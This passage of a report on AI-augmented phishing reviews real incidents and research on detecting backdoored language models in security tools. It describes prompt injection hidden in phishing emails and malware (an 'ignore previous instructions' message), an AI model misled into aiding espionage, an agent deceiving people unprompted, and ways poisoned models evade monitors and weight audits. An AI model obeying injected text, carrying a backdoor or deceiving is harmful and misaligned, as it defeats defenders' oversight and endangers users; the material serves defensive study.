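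*Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) included simulated messages from compromised accounts in a small comparison of security tools. A tool that displayed DKIM and DMARC details didn't detect the manipulation in the text, while one that analysed the text flagged all the phishing messages. The researchers had built the second tool themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

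Once an attacker gets past the sender checks, the filter depends more heavily on its language model, which the attacker may have compromised.

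## Incidents and threat reports

The two best-documented attacks involving companies' own AI tools, on Salesloft Drift in 2025 and Binance in 2026, both relied on stolen access, and neither shows signs that the attackers altered a model's weights. Criminals have also hidden text meant for AI tools in phishing emails, and they use chatbots to prepare attacks. Each case is evidence for a different step between a compromised defender and a large phishing campaign.

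| Case | What the attackers used | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Binance theft, 2026 | Employees' computers and credentials, then an internal AI tool | Intruders can turn a firm's AI tool against it and go unnoticed for weeks |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Access tokens belonging to an AI chat agent | One supplier can expose hundreds of firms |
| Hidden text in phishing emails, 2025 | Text that a defensive model might read | Criminals try to mislead defensive models |
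| Criminals' use of chatbots, 2025–26 | Ordinary AI models | AI helps attackers produce messages and run operations |
| A defensive model with poisoned weights | – | No confirmed case |

### A theft that began with a job interview

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. It may be the largest financial theft ever. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies involvement. Binance published its account of the attack on 3 November. The fullest summaries are *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026).

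The first break-in came in June. An engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets, which hold and send its cryptocurrency, wanted Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Apple computers. The engineer clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a version the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

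In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director made contact through a genuine recruitment platform. A supposed HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to build trust. Near the end of the second interview, the engineer was told to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that ran during setup. The malware replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a malicious version that took commands from the attackers' server, and the computer's security software did not detect it.

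On 20 October the attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two members of the wallet team. One was the engineer they had targeted in June, whose new computer held a digital credential for deploying software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the stolen credentials and ran a script that started the theft. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent 233 million units of the currency XRP to an address the attackers controlled.

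An internal alert about large transfers prompted Binance to investigate. Suspending withdrawals did not stop all the thefts, and Binance had to devise new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first. About $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, ended up frozen.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes five months of preparation, but the attackers may not have had access throughout, because Binance dealt with the June infection. The second engineer downloaded the malware in September, between 29 and 58 days before the theft. Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne mentions anyone at Binance noticing that infection, or the misuse of the AI tool, before the large transfers. Even 29 days is about twice the median of 14 days in Mandiant's investigations of intrusions in 2025.

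A better mail filter would probably not have helped, because the attackers reached the second engineer through a recruitment platform, interviews and a chat app. They also spent months targeting a few engineers rather than sending thousands of phishing emails. The theft shows how much damage social engineering can do, but it provides little evidence about whether AI lets attackers do it at scale.

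### What the AI tool did

Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. According to Muncaster, the attackers accessed the tool through the second engineer's computer and used it to compromise the other two computers. Muncaster does not explain what the tool normally did or how it gave them control of those computers.

If the tool could run commands on colleagues' computers, the attackers may have needed only the second engineer's ordinary access to it, and Binance could have prevented the attack by giving the tool fewer permissions. They might instead have stolen the tool's own credentials, or used the tool to pass a malicious file to people who trusted it. To stop such a file, Binance would have had to check what the tool sent out.

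None of the published details suggest that the attackers altered any model's weights. They had little reason to, since they already controlled the computer of someone who could use the tool. Binance says it has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which is consistent with an access problem, although a cautious company might rebuild a tool after any serious intrusion.

There is also no indication that the tool filtered messages or sorted security alerts. It helped the attackers move from one computer to others, so the case is closer to a hijacked agent than to a defensive tool that misses certain attacks, although it isn't clear that the tool was an agent.

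EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* reports that Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, said on 28 November that the company had loosened some staff permissions as it adopted AI that year. Binance will now limit employees to the information their jobs require, and has invited three outside security companies to audit it. The looser permissions may have contributed to the theft, but the article does not link the two.

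Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, thinks the victim's AI tool was the only new element of the hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says the other steps used familiar methods that didn't require a model: a tampered program, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

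The attackers may still have used a language model. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. A language model could have helped the attackers choose an engineer or prepare an interviewer's story, but Binance's account neither confirms nor rules this out. If they did use one, it may have saved them time without changing the attack.

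Segal also identifies a weakness in relying on employees to report attacks. Someone who becomes suspicious after a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to having looked for another job on a company laptop. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance, but suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for making such a report.

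Segal also advises running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. This would contain the malware even if the engineer noticed nothing wrong. Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity during video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews. Using a virtual machine doesn't require buying that product.

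### One chat agent and hundreds of organisations

In 2025 attackers stole access tokens used by Drift, a chat agent from Salesloft that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. The tokens let Drift connect without a password to other software these companies use, such as Salesforce, which stores their customer records.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of Mandiant's investigation. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's systems. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections.

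Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the thefts for Google and report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that, from about 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and other credentials. On 9 August they also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

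Cloudflare, which itself sells security services, was one of the victims. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed the attack from its logs. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning how much data it held and how many requests the system would accept. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Salesloft revoked the stolen tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare learned of the theft only when Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, 11 days after the first login.

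Salesloft and Google describe stolen credentials, and neither mentions an altered model. The stolen tokens gave the attackers direct access to the data, so they did not need to mislead the chat agent or even use it. They could have done the same with tokens from a product that contained no AI. AI agents increase the exposure mainly because they need access to a firm's other systems to be useful.

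The Drift attack also weakens Segal's claim that the Binance theft was the first large incident to raise the question of what attackers can do with a company's AI tools. In that attack, a year before the theft, attackers used an AI product's access to enter hundreds of companies. Segal's claim holds only if it is limited to attacks that used the AI tool itself, and Binance has not described its tool in enough detail to show that the theft was such an attack.

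The case is relevant to phishing defence mainly because of its scale. Suppose the supplier of a triage agent held tokens that let it manage alerts for 700 customers. Anyone who stole those tokens could close phishing reports for all 700 without planting a backdoor or writing text that misleads the model. In the records, the closed reports might look like the agent's normal work.

But stolen tokens leave evidence that a backdoor would not. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published list of internet addresses, so they could treat a token used from any other address as suspicious. Cloudflare recommends restricting such connections to approved addresses. This safeguard would not stop a poisoned triage agent, which would use its own credentials and usual address to close reports.

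The stolen data could itself be used for phishing. Cloudflare's support cases contained customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and correspondence about technical problems. A fraudster could write to a customer about a real problem and quote the company's last reply. Cloudflare expected the attackers to use data from across the affected organisations in targeted attacks, but its account doesn't document any. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them.

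### Hidden text in real phishing emails

Attackers have begun to include prompts in phishing emails for the AI models that scan them. In August 2025 a security researcher who publishes as Anurag described a phishing email disguised as a Gmail notice about an expiring password. The visible message urged the recipient to log in, but the email's source also contained a long chatbot-style prompt that called for elaborate, multi-step reasoning. Anurag thought the prompt was meant to distract or delay an AI tool in a SOC so that it would not flag the malicious link.

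The email is evidence that somebody tried prompt injection, but nobody has shown that the passage made a particular product miss the email. The passage also used instructions rather than a believable cover story, and cover stories were often more effective in the experiments described earlier.

In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a similar attempt in malware. The program contained text telling an AI model to ignore its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tried the program on two OpenAI models, and the text did not mislead either of them.

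Both examples are public because a person found the text and recognised it. A successful injection would be less likely to reach a researcher, because the model would label the email safe and an analyst would have no reason to open it. The known examples therefore probably overrepresent crude attempts. They show that attackers expect AI models to read their messages, but not how often injection succeeds.

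### What AI companies see criminals doing

Microsoft, Google and Anthropic publish reports about attackers who use AI. In September 2025 Microsoft described a phishing campaign sent from a small business's hijacked email account. The attachment disguised its malicious code with business vocabulary, and Microsoft's AI classified the code as probably written by a language model. The attackers' use of AI mainly helped to hide the code, but Microsoft's filter still blocked the campaign.

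In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed hackers were using its Gemini models for research, programming and phishing material. The hackers worked faster but had not developed new kinds of attack. More recent cases involve more automation. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in the column *AI & Law*, describes one that Google disclosed in September 2026. An attacker who had broken into a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours.

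Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users was offering AI models, including Anthropic's own Claude, to romance scammers. This suggests that criminals now have access to the persuasive ability measured in human trials, although the number of users doesn't show how many people the scammers defrauded.

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers had told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security company with defensive tests. Claude was not defending the victims, but similar claims that work was approved have misled triage models in experiments.

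These reports show that criminals use AI for parts of phishing and intrusion, but not how common this is, because each company sees mainly the use of its own models and attacks on its own customers. An attacker who runs an open model on a private computer, as the researchers did in the German university trial, would not appear in Anthropic's or Google's records. The companies also choose which cases to describe, usually without saying how many similar ones they found.

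In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, an AI agent deceived real people although nobody had prompted it to. The test shows how an agent may behave when it pursues a task, but it is not evidence that attackers have compromised an agent that defends a company.

### What companies leave out

A company that has suffered an attack usually controls most of the evidence. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account. Mandiant's later summary says they used GitHub access tokens, but not how they obtained them. Binance's account is similarly incomplete about its AI tool. Companies may have good reasons for leaving out details, such as keeping information from other attackers or avoiding claims they can't yet support. But the missing details would often show whether a model, its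 inputs or its credentials failed.

Cloudflare was much more open, publishing a timeline accurate to the second. It could do so because records of the attacker's logins and requests remained after the attacker deleted the export job. A model that wrongly labels an email safe may leave only a verdict and a plausible explanation, so even a company that wanted to publish everything might have little to disclose.

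Companies are more willing to publicise their successes. The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026) covers a Binance announcement from May, five months before the theft. Binance said that in the first quarter of 2026 alone it had protected $1.98 billion from 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts, or about $86 per attempt. These figures depend on an assumption about how much customers would otherwise have lost. They also omit the attempts that the system missed, so they can't show how well it works.

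The October theft is consistent with that announcement, because the thieves got in through Binance's engineers rather than by deceiving its customers. Binance also said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, but one intrusion it failed to stop cost it billions, which shows why a count of blocked attacks is a poor guide to a company's overall risk.

Security companies have a further reason to be selective, since they sell protection against the attacks they describe. A report in which a company's product catches an AI-written phishing email also advertises that product. The technical details may still be accurate, and outsiders can check some of them, such as malicious files and internet addresses. Claims about how fast a threat is growing are harder to check because they depend on data that only the company holds.

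### No confirmed poisoned defender

No publicly confirmed incident involves a defensive model whose poisoned weights let attacks through. Matsuoka had found no confirmed backdoor in any released model by 5 August 2026, and Binance's account of the later theft does not confirm one either.

The closest real cases are the attempts to poison Gmail's spam classifier that NIST records. Criminals tried at scale to corrupt the filter through its training data, but they aimed to shift its general judgement rather than plant a hidden trigger in a language model.

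Reports of "malicious models" can make poisoning seem more common than the evidence shows, because some describe malware inside a model file. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face whose files could run harmful code on a computer that loaded them. Such code attacks the computer directly, and the model's weights may be normal. A firm that downloaded one of these files for its SOC could suffer a serious intrusion, but security software can look for the code without analysing the model's behaviour.

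The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist. When a phishing email gets through, a company may record that the filter missed it and never investigate why, because filters miss emails every day. Suppose attackers had poisoned ten defensive models, and investigators had a 5% chance of identifying the cause in each case. There would be a 60% chance that nobody had confirmed any of them. If investigators had a 50% chance in each case, that figure would fall to 0.1%. Nobody knows the real chance of identifying the cause, but it is probably low for a backdoor that affects only a few messages.

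A better reason to think poisoned defensive models are rare is that attackers have had easier options. The thieves at Binance and Drift used stolen credentials, so they did not have to wait for a victim to install a particular model. But both groups prepared for months, and a group that patient might consider poisoning worthwhile if companies made credentials harder to steal, or if one widely used model protected enough valuable targets.

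To confirm that a model had been compromised, investigators would need a copy of the exact model running at the time and the messages it misjudged, as well as the kinds of login records and network logs used at Cloudflare. They would then have to show that a specific trigger caused the errors and that somebody had put it there deliberately. Errors made by a clean model can look much the same from outside, as when clean models dismissed many of Alice's alerts.

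## Tests of methods for finding a poisoned model

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, few or none of which will contain a backdoor's trigger. If one test item in 10,000 contained the trigger, a backdoor that always worked would change the score by at most 0.01 percentage points, which is less than the usual difference between two clean training runs.

Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks on the agents they had trained to upload credentials once the system date reached 2026. The larger poisoned agents averaged within 0.6 points of the original model. To look for signs of damage, the researchers then compared poisoned agents with agents trained only on clean conversations, using four benchmarks that cover truthfulness, social bias and unnecessary refusals. The larger poisoned agent scored within 0.3 points of its clean counterpart on truthfulness and did better on refusals.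 It did much worse on one of the bias tests (84.6 against 92.3), but the smaller agent had no such gap. The researchers had only one clean agent of each size, so they couldn't rule out chance.

The results in *ToxScreen* are more encouraging for such tests, because some of its poisoned models differed from clean ones by up to 10 points on the same truthfulness benchmark. However, models with a backdoor that suppressed refusals scored lower than clean ones, while models with a backdoor that produced negative writing scored higher. A defender would need a clean version of the model to notice either change, and a firm that downloads a finished model rarely has one.

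Other methods look directly for the hidden behaviour or its trigger. A defender's options depend on whether they have access to only the model's outputs or also to its weights, training data or a trusted clean model.

### Watching what the model does

Anyone who runs an agent can add a runtime monitor, a separate check on the agent's actions before or while they take effect. Pallakonda and colleagues built one with two stages. A small classifier examines every command. If it marks a command as critical, a language model reads the conversation to judge whether the user's request justified that command. They tested the monitor on 10,007 recorded commands.

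| Monitor | Uploads caught | False alarm rate | Average time per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| Classifier and gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.66 seconds |

The classifier had never seen this upload during training, which makes the result more impressive. But every malicious command in the test was the same upload, so the monitor's 100% score is for recognising one attack in thousands of different conversations, and the test didn't measure how many other attacks it would catch. Adding the smallest language model made detection slightly worse, because it cleared two uploads that the classifier had flagged.

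*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which the agent checks itself for inconsistencies. At each step, the agent compares its action with its stated reasoning. When it finishes, it reconstructs the user's instruction from that reasoning and compares the result with the real instruction. The first check can catch a malicious action that the reasoning omits, and the second can catch one that the reasoning includes. In one database experiment, this defence reduced the attack success rate to 4%, while the other defences left it above 90%. Its weakness is that the poisoned model runs both checks itself, so an attacker might train it to approve its own actions.

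### Searching the weights for a trigger

A defender who has a model's weights can test it under unusual settings, such as a high temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Pallakonda and colleagues gave their agents ordinary requests, with no 2026 date, at very high temperatures. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned agents attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of requests. The clean agents, which had never learned to do this, made no attempts in 12,000 trials.

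This high-temperature probing doesn't require the trigger, but the defender has to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appears. The researchers searched for an address they had chosen themselves. They suggest using the monitor's classifier instead, but haven't tested that on other attacks.

*ToxScreen* studies a defender who knows which behaviour to fear but not what triggers it, and who has no training data or clean version of the model. It tests three searches on about 800 poisoned models built for the study, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The searches use gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect the output. They never recovered a planted trigger, but they did find other strings that got past the models' refusals.

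A simpler method did better. The researchers mixed the planted trigger in with about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17.

This shows that a defender who tries the right trigger will often recognise it, but not that the defender would think to try it. The researchers had put the trigger on the list, and they inserted every candidate in the position the trigger had during training. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs of the model. Testing every ordered pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion runs, and a trigger such as a supplier's full name may be longer than two tokens.

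*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get candidate triggers from the model itself. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. When the researchers gave such a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, it often produced whole training examples, including the trigger.

The scanner collects 510 outputs in this way, using different settings, and picks out recurring strings. It then puts fragments of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its choice of words becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one. It then tests whether any of the ten best candidates sets off suspicious behaviour.

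The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed hateful sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

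The scanner missed five fixed-sentence cases because it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it too low. All the triggers were fixed strings, and no model had more than 14 billion weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner can't examine models available only through an online service, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

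The scanner also depends on memorisation, which may vary. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Triggers defined by meaning are also harder to find with other methods. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

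### Checking the training data

A firm that fine-tunes its own triage model can inspect the training examples first. In Karlsen and Eilertsen's poisoned dataset, 100 of the 950 alerts labelled "benign" were Alice's malicious ones. An analyst who rechecked 30 of the 950 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong label.

Poisoned examples are much harder to find in a larger dataset, because a backdoor's success depends more on their number than on their share of the data. Suppose an attacker hid 750 wrong labels among 100,000 alerts marked benign. An analyst who checked 30 alerts at random would have only a 20% chance of finding a wrong label, and would need to check about 300 for a 90% chance. Sorting the alerts by user would quickly expose a backdoor tied to Alice, but the analyst would have to think of sorting by the feature the attacker had chosen.

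A defender may also be able to weaken a backdoor without finding it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes planting a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. This training also substantially weakened the unknown backdoor, apparently because backdoors with the same purpose cause similar changes in a model's internal activity. The method works with or without the original training data.

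The method requires the defender to know what the attacker wants the model to do. With a triage model, the defender can easily guess that the attacker wants it to dismiss real attacks. But the main experiments used backdoors that made chatbots answer harmful requests, so the method's effect on security verdicts is uncertain. The firm also couldn't use the method to find out whether its model had been poisoned.

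### Comparing the model with a clean one

A defender with a trusted clean model can examine what training changed. All fine-tuning moves a model's weights, so Pallakonda and colleagues tested whether poisoned training moves them further. The largest shift in any part of the smaller poisoned agent was 2.2 times that in its clean counterpart, and for the larger agent the ratio was 1.46.

A defender can't set a general threshold for this shift, because the larger clean agent had shifted about four times as far as the smaller poisoned one. The audit requires a clean model trained with the same recipe, and the publisher of a poisoned model can misstate the recipe. The researchers also trained their clean agents on the publisher's own data with the poisoned half removed, which a real defender would be unlikely to have.

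The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* needs only the original base model and about five clean models fine-tuned from it, which can be for other tasks. It calculates how strongly the suspect model's changed weights act on each token in the vocabulary, then looks for tokens that stand out compared with the clean models. The comparison is necessary because all fine-tuning of a base model tends to affect the same tokens. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answer about Peru, and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

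The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, without running the suspect models. These models were tiny, with about 360 million weights. An attacker who knew the method could also train a model to avoid leaving the trace the method looks for. This defeated the method in both designs tested, and the backdoors still worked every time.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several such methods on a model with 4 billion weights. The best method translates changes in the weights into words. In 11 of 12 settings, its top ten words included one that described the hidden behaviour. Attackers could train the poisoned model to match the clean one on ordinary text, which would evade methods that compare outputs or internal activity, or rearrange the model's internal units, which would evade methods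 that compare weights. No single method resisted both attacks.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One trigger-finding method ranked the trigger just as highly in these harmless models. A triage model may likewise have learned to notice a particular supplier simply because that supplier appeared often in its training data.

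Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the two models' activity still differs. The clean model hasn't been trained on the trigger, so it can't learn to imitate the suspect's response to it. One of their backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter stood out the most, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor.

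A defender can therefore get close to a trigger without guessing it if the trigger has a meaning and related prompts exist. An arbitrary string has no related prompts. When the researchers trained a model to evade this method, the Harry Potter backdoor worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. They tried this evasion training on only one backdoor, and all the models they examined had 7 to 9 billion weights.

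No test is guaranteed to find every backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* explains that cryptographers have proved that someone who constructs certain kinds of network directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of the weights. These proofs don't cover backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples, which may be easier to find.

### When the only symptom is the word "benign"

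Several of the methods look for strange commands or hateful sentences in a model's output. A poisoned triage model never produces these, because it only has to answer "benign", which is the correct answer for most alerts.

| Method | What would happen with a triage model |
|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | It would see a routine closure, so it would have to judge the alert itself |
| Consistency check | It would help only if the model's reasoning contradicted its verdict |
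| High-temperature probing | Clean models would also answer "benign", so the word would prove nothing |
| Trigger recovery from leaked data | It could supply candidates, but the scoring would need changing |
| Reading changes in the weights | It might reveal a trigger, but also names that are harmless |
| Imitation by a clean model | It might pick out unusual alerts whatever the verdict |

The scoring in Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner would need to change for a triage model. For the fixed-sentence backdoors, the scanner looked for a string that made the model give similar answers to different questions. A triage model's answers are similar and highly predictable even without such a string. The defender could instead take alerts that the model correctly calls malicious and look for a string that makes it call them benign.

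Bullwinkel and colleagues note that older methods of reconstructing triggers may work on classifiers with few outputs but work poorly with the huge vocabularies of language models. A triage model that can answer only "benign" or "malicious" is such a classifier, so some of the older methods may work better on it than on a chatbot.

The closest experiment is in *ToxScreen*, where some models labelled prompts with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". The trigger made poisoned models with 1, 12 and 70 billion weights label most harmful prompts "safe", while the clean versions showed no comparable response to any candidate trigger. A defender who has the trigger can easily detect such a blind spot.

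The results for other models were harder to interpret. In one with 7 billion weights, 22 other tokens misled the classifier more often than the trigger did. In one with 4 billion, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of the random tokens also changed the verdict to "safe". The test would still have been useful for showing that almost any extra word could mislead this classifier and that nobody should rely on it.

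### Changing the name and keeping the alert

A firm can list the names an attacker would be likely to use instead of searching the whole vocabulary. It can take an alert about a real attack, change only the user's name and compare the model's verdicts. This substitution test needs only the model's outputs, so a firm could use it even on a model it rents from a vendor.

Suppose a firm has 4,000 employees. It selects 20 malicious alerts that its model classifies correctly under several ordinary names, then submits each alert under every employee's name. The model must give 80,000 verdicts, which takes about 22 hours at one per second. The tester has to change the name everywhere it appears, including in email addresses and logins, because a mismatch could affect the verdict.

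Some verdicts will change by chance, as Gemini 4's did in Canale's experiment. If each verdict independently had a 10% chance of changing to "benign", a typical harmless name would produce two dismissals out of 20. The chance that at least one of 4,000 harmless names would produce ten or more is about 3%. A name that triggered a backdoor 90% of the time would produce about 18, so a threshold of ten would clearly separate it from the harmless names.

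The table shows the results the firm might get for Alice if it also included attacks that had originally involved her. The figures are illustrative and leave out chance variation.

| Condition of the model | Attacks dismissed under Alice's name | Same attacks dismissed under other names |
|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Has a backdoor triggered by Alice's name | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
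| Calls every alert benign | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Has a backdoor triggered by other text in these alerts | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Has a backdoor triggered by something absent from these alerts | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

This test would settle the doubt about Karlsen and Eilertsen's poisoned models. A model that treats Alice differently has a dangerous blind spot, but an attacker may not have caused it. If Alice's ordinary work often sets off false alarms, a clean model might have learned to dismiss alerts that mention her.

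The last two rows of the table show the test's main weakness. If the trigger is a phrase in the email, the name of an outside supplier or a future date, changing the employee's name won't reveal it.

Similar names can also mislead the tester. One *ToxScreen* backdoor responded to Joe Biden's name, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of cases. A tester who replaced Biden with Obama would have seen no difference and might have concluded that the name didn't matter. The replacements should therefore include very different names and neutral labels such as "User 17".

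*Lethe* (2025) describes a backdoor that activates only when several words all appear in different parts of the prompt. It also describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), an attacker can also spread the parts of a trigger across a conversation. *MetaBackdoor* describes a trigger based on the position of text instead of its content, so changing a name would not reveal it.

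A firm could vary more features, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Testing every combination of 4,000 employees, 1,000 suppliers and 365 dates on 20 alerts would take about 29 billion verdicts. Testing each feature separately would take only about 107,000, but would miss a backdoor that needs a particular supplier on a particular date. A sensible compromise is to test the combinations most valuable to an attacker, such as those involving the largest suppliers and the staff who can approve payments.

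### What a signature proves

A firm can also check where its model came from. A publisher can compute a short fingerprint of a model file, called a hash, and sign the hash with a private key. The firm computes the hash of the file it received and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed even one weight since the publisher signed the file, the check fails.

This protects against someone who replaces the file on a sharing platform or during a download. It would not have stopped the credential-stealing agents, because in that scenario the attacker is the publisher and can sign the poisoned file.

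Pallakonda and colleagues also warn that people who repackage popular models in compressed versions for ordinary computers could add a backdoor in the process. Compression changes the stored weights, so the original signature no longer applies. The user has to either trust whoever made the compressed copy or download the signed original and compress it themselves.

A record of a model's origin can list the base model, the training data, the software and the people responsible for each step. A signature on the record shows who vouched for it and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest publisher can leave the poisoned examples out of the record. The record is stronger evidence if an independent party observed the training or can repeat it.

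Even an incomplete record can help after someone discovers a poisoned model. If a firm knows which base model each of its products uses, it can tell whether its filter, its triage agent or both are affected. It can also use the record to choose the right base model for the comparison methods.

A valid signature and an accurate record would not reveal a backdoor in a model whose publisher had unknowingly trained it on poisoned web text.

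## Monitoring and limiting a defensive agent in use

A poisoned model may pass every test before deployment, so a firm also needs ways to notice its mistakes in daily use and limit the damage. For phishing, the most important mistake is wrongly closing an alert, because that ends the investigation.

### Agents that challenge each other

One approach is to have several agents examine each alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them caused by attacks, from four days of recorded activity on a company network. The agent received one alert at a time and could search the surrounding logs before closing or escalating it.

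They first tested five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1. The simplest made a few searches and answered. Others took a majority vote of three investigations or reviewed their own decisions. Every approach missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. In one approach, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones.

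Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which gives the model three separate roles. An investigator searches the logs and proposes a verdict. A challenger sees the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for errors and gaps. A judge then decides or asks for more evidence, and it needs stronger grounds to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% that came from attacks, while the other approaches escalated 8.5% to 14.0%.

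The challenger and the judge seem to have contributed little to the fall in missed attacks. Tsegai and colleagues removed roles in turn on a subset of 300 alerts, and their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Roles | Attacks missed, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 4 | 5 |
| Investigator and challenger | 3 | 9 |
| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 |
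| All three | 4 | 1 |

Without the judge, the investigator missed as many attacks as the full design did. In the main test, the judge overruled the investigator 31 times, always to close a harmless alert that the investigator would have escalated. It never caught an attack that the investigator had missed. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from the investigator's instructions, which warn that a wrong closure is worse than a wrong escalation and that an empty search doesn't prove an alert harmless.

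The benchmark may also be easier than a real SOC. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed only 2.2% of the attacks and raised no false alarms. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 and raised two false alarms among 337 alerts. Tsegai and colleagues don't list phishing among the attacks in either scenario.

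### When every role runs on the poisoned model

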